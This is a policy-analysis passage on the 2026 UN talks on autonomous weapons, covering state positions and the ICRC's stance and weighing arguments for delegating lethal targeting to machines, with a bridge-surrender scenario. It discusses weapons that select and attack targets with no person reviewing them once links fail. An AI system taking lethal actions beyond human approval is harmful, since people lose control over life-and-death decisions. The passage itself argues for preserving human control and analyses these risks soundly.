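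The convention's seventh review conference, held from 16 to 20 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The governments agreed to work on a text but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and press reports differed on whether formal negotiations had started. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

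About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia went further than the other two, and its procedural objections led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine depends heavily on drones, but a future protocol would put it at little disadvantage now, and its own commanders have argued that people should make the final decision.

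The ban China has favoured would allow more autonomous weapons than it first appears to. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China supported banning only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human expectations. If the ban applied only to weapons with all five features, it would not cover a weapon that had an off switch.

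The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council three days later that no weapon should put fighting beyond the limits of human control (ICRC, 2026).

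Some observers think supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should be ready to negotiate it in a forum where no state has a veto. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the lack of a veto allowed them to agree on strong treaties. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too, but it could still influence the allies who fight beside them.

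### The case for delegation

Drones lose their links to operators most often near the enemy, so a weapon that has to wait for its operator's command may fail where an army needs it most. How much this supports full delegation depends on when the links fail. The next table compares the results of launching 100 attack drones under two hypothetical levels of jamming.

| | Moderate jamming | Heavy jamming |
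|---|---|---|
| Link lasts until impact | 40 | 10 |
| Link fails after the operator chooses a target | 40 | 20 |
| Link fails before he can choose | 20 | 70 |
| Drones able to attack by remote control only | 40 | 10 |
| With terminal guidance | 80 | 30 |
| With full delegation | 100 | 100 |

Under moderate jamming, terminal guidance provides two-thirds of the gain and leaves every choice of target to a person. Under heavy jamming it provides less than a quarter, and the pressure to delegate fully will be much stronger. An army can first try other remedies, such as drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers can't affect. Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, claims that Russia has already gone further than terminal guidance with the V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose its own targets without a link to an operator. In the extra 70 attacks in the table, no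 person has seen the target.

Speed is a good reason to delegate the decision to fire on incoming missiles, because a person may have only seconds to respond. The American exemptions for defensive weapons reflect this. Speed is a poor reason to delegate when the target is a bunker or a parked truck. The argument that an army must match the enemy's speed applies mostly when the two sides' machines are shooting at each other.

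Massed drones create a different difficulty, since an army can't find an operator for each one. The Pentagon is moving towards such numbers, and in September 2026 it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply cheap autonomous systems across the armed forces (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Suppose 200 drones each need one decision about a target, and each decision takes 15 seconds. Ten operators could make all the decisions in five minutes. That is plenty if the drones reach their targets over half an hour, but if they all arrive in the same minute, the army needs 50 operators. Planning the attack in waves may therefore preserve human choice with fewer operators.

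Supporters also argue that machines might make fewer mistakes, because they don't panic or take revenge and can hold fire without risking a soldier's life. A remotely controlled robot has the last advantage too, since its operator is also out of danger. Even with a lower error rate, machines can make more mistakes in total if they attack more often. If people attack 100 targets and 3 per cent of those attacks are wrong, they make three mistakes. Machines that attack 1,000 targets with an error rate of 2 per cent make 20. Whether that is better depends partly on whether the extra 900 attacks were worth making.

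### The case against

The objection that machines can't identify targets reliably is serious for people and ordinary vehicles, as the evidence on recognition software shows, but weaker for targets that emit a distinctive signal, such as working radars. Israel's Harpy drone has searched for and attacked radars since the early 1990s. The difference between these targets supports restricting delegation by target and place rather than banning every weapon that selects its own targets. Even for radars, someone has to establish beforehand that no civilian or friendly radar is transmitting in the search area.

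Critics also fear a gap in responsibility. A machine can't stand trial, and the commander who sent it may not have intended or foreseen the killing. The reply is that he chose to use the weapon, and that the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do. This only partly closes the gap. A state can pay compensation without proof of what the commander foresaw, but a criminal court usually has to establish what he knew or intended. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how a commander would be responsible if drones hunted down scattered tanks and broke the law. The Patriot shootings left a similar gap even though people were at the controls, so delegation did not create the problem, but it could make such cases much more common.

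An autonomous weapon may also start or widen a fight that no government wanted. Suppose each side of a ceasefire line has 100 armed robots that fire when they detect an attack, and each robot has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any night. One of the 200 will fire by mistake about once every five nights. A lieutenant on the other side might wait to find out what happened, but a robot that returns fire automatically won't. If the first shot hits a robot rather than a soldier, it may cause less anger and governments might back down more easily, but there is little evidence either way. On a ceasefire line, requiring a person's approval even for return fire would be safer.

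The argument from dignity holds that nobody should die through a process in which no person considered whether to kill him, so it applies even to a machine that makes no errors. The ICRC similarly urges states never to leave decisions about life and death to machines (ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026)). Defenders of delegation answer that a gunner rarely sees the people his shells kill, and that a soldier killed by mistake is no better off because a human made the mistake. But the gunner or his commander at least decided to attack that place at that time. If that decision matters only because it prevents mistakes, a sufficiently accurate machine would meet the objection, but if it has moral value in itself, no improvement in software can make it acceptable to fully delegate attacks on people.

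### Armed men at the bridge

Suppose the armed picket described earlier is watching its bridge, 25 kilometres north of the brigade, when its link fails. Eight men with rifles approach on foot. At 300 metres, three of them raise their hands while the other five keep walking with their rifles slung. They will reach the robots in just over three and a half minutes. The picket's drone needs 25 minutes to carry pictures to the brigade, so nobody there can judge the men in time.

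If the communications link fails, a gun that needs human approval will not fire. A gun that gives its operator 30 seconds to veto an attack will fire, unless its designers have made it stop when the link fails. Letting a gun complete an attack already approved is also dangerous, because if a lieutenant chose a group of men as targets a minute before losing the link, the gun may shoot them after they have surrendered.

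Under full delegation, the software has to recognise the surrender. If it correctly interprets each pair of raised hands 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 14 per cent chance of missing at least one of the three. Even if it recognises all three, it still has to determine what to do about the other five. They may be enemy soldiers who are still fighting, and therefore lawful targets, or they may be about to surrender too. They may also be a friendly patrol bringing in three prisoners. A burst aimed at them could easily hit the men with their hands up.

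A soldier would probably shout at the men to stop and put down their rifles, at real risk to himself if the surrender was a trick. The robot could play the same order through a loudspeaker without risking anyone on its own side, but it would have to interpret the response, and it couldn't search or guard them.

Supporters of delegation are right that jamming has removed any chance of human judgement here, but their other arguments do little to support delegation in this case. The men need five hours to walk to the brigade, so there is no hurry, and eight men don't require a swarm. A robot's ability to wait is a reason for it to hold fire. The army may lose two robots and a machine gun by holding fire, but the picket's job is to give warning, and the drone can still do that.

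The answer is harder if 20 soldiers are asleep behind the bridge, because they might die if the gun holds fire. However, soldiers near enough to need the gun's protection are usually near enough to control it by cable, and one of them can stay awake. If an attacker kills the sentry first, a gun that could return fire by itself might save the others. But such a gun would select people as targets, so no American exemption would cover it, and it would have to pass both senior reviews.

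For the original picket, the order should cancel all permission to fire at people as soon as the link fails, even if the lieutenant has already chosen them as targets, because a man on foot can raise his hands within a second. A weapon locked onto a moving tank could reasonably keep its permission for a few more seconds, since the crew can hardly climb out and surrender in that time.
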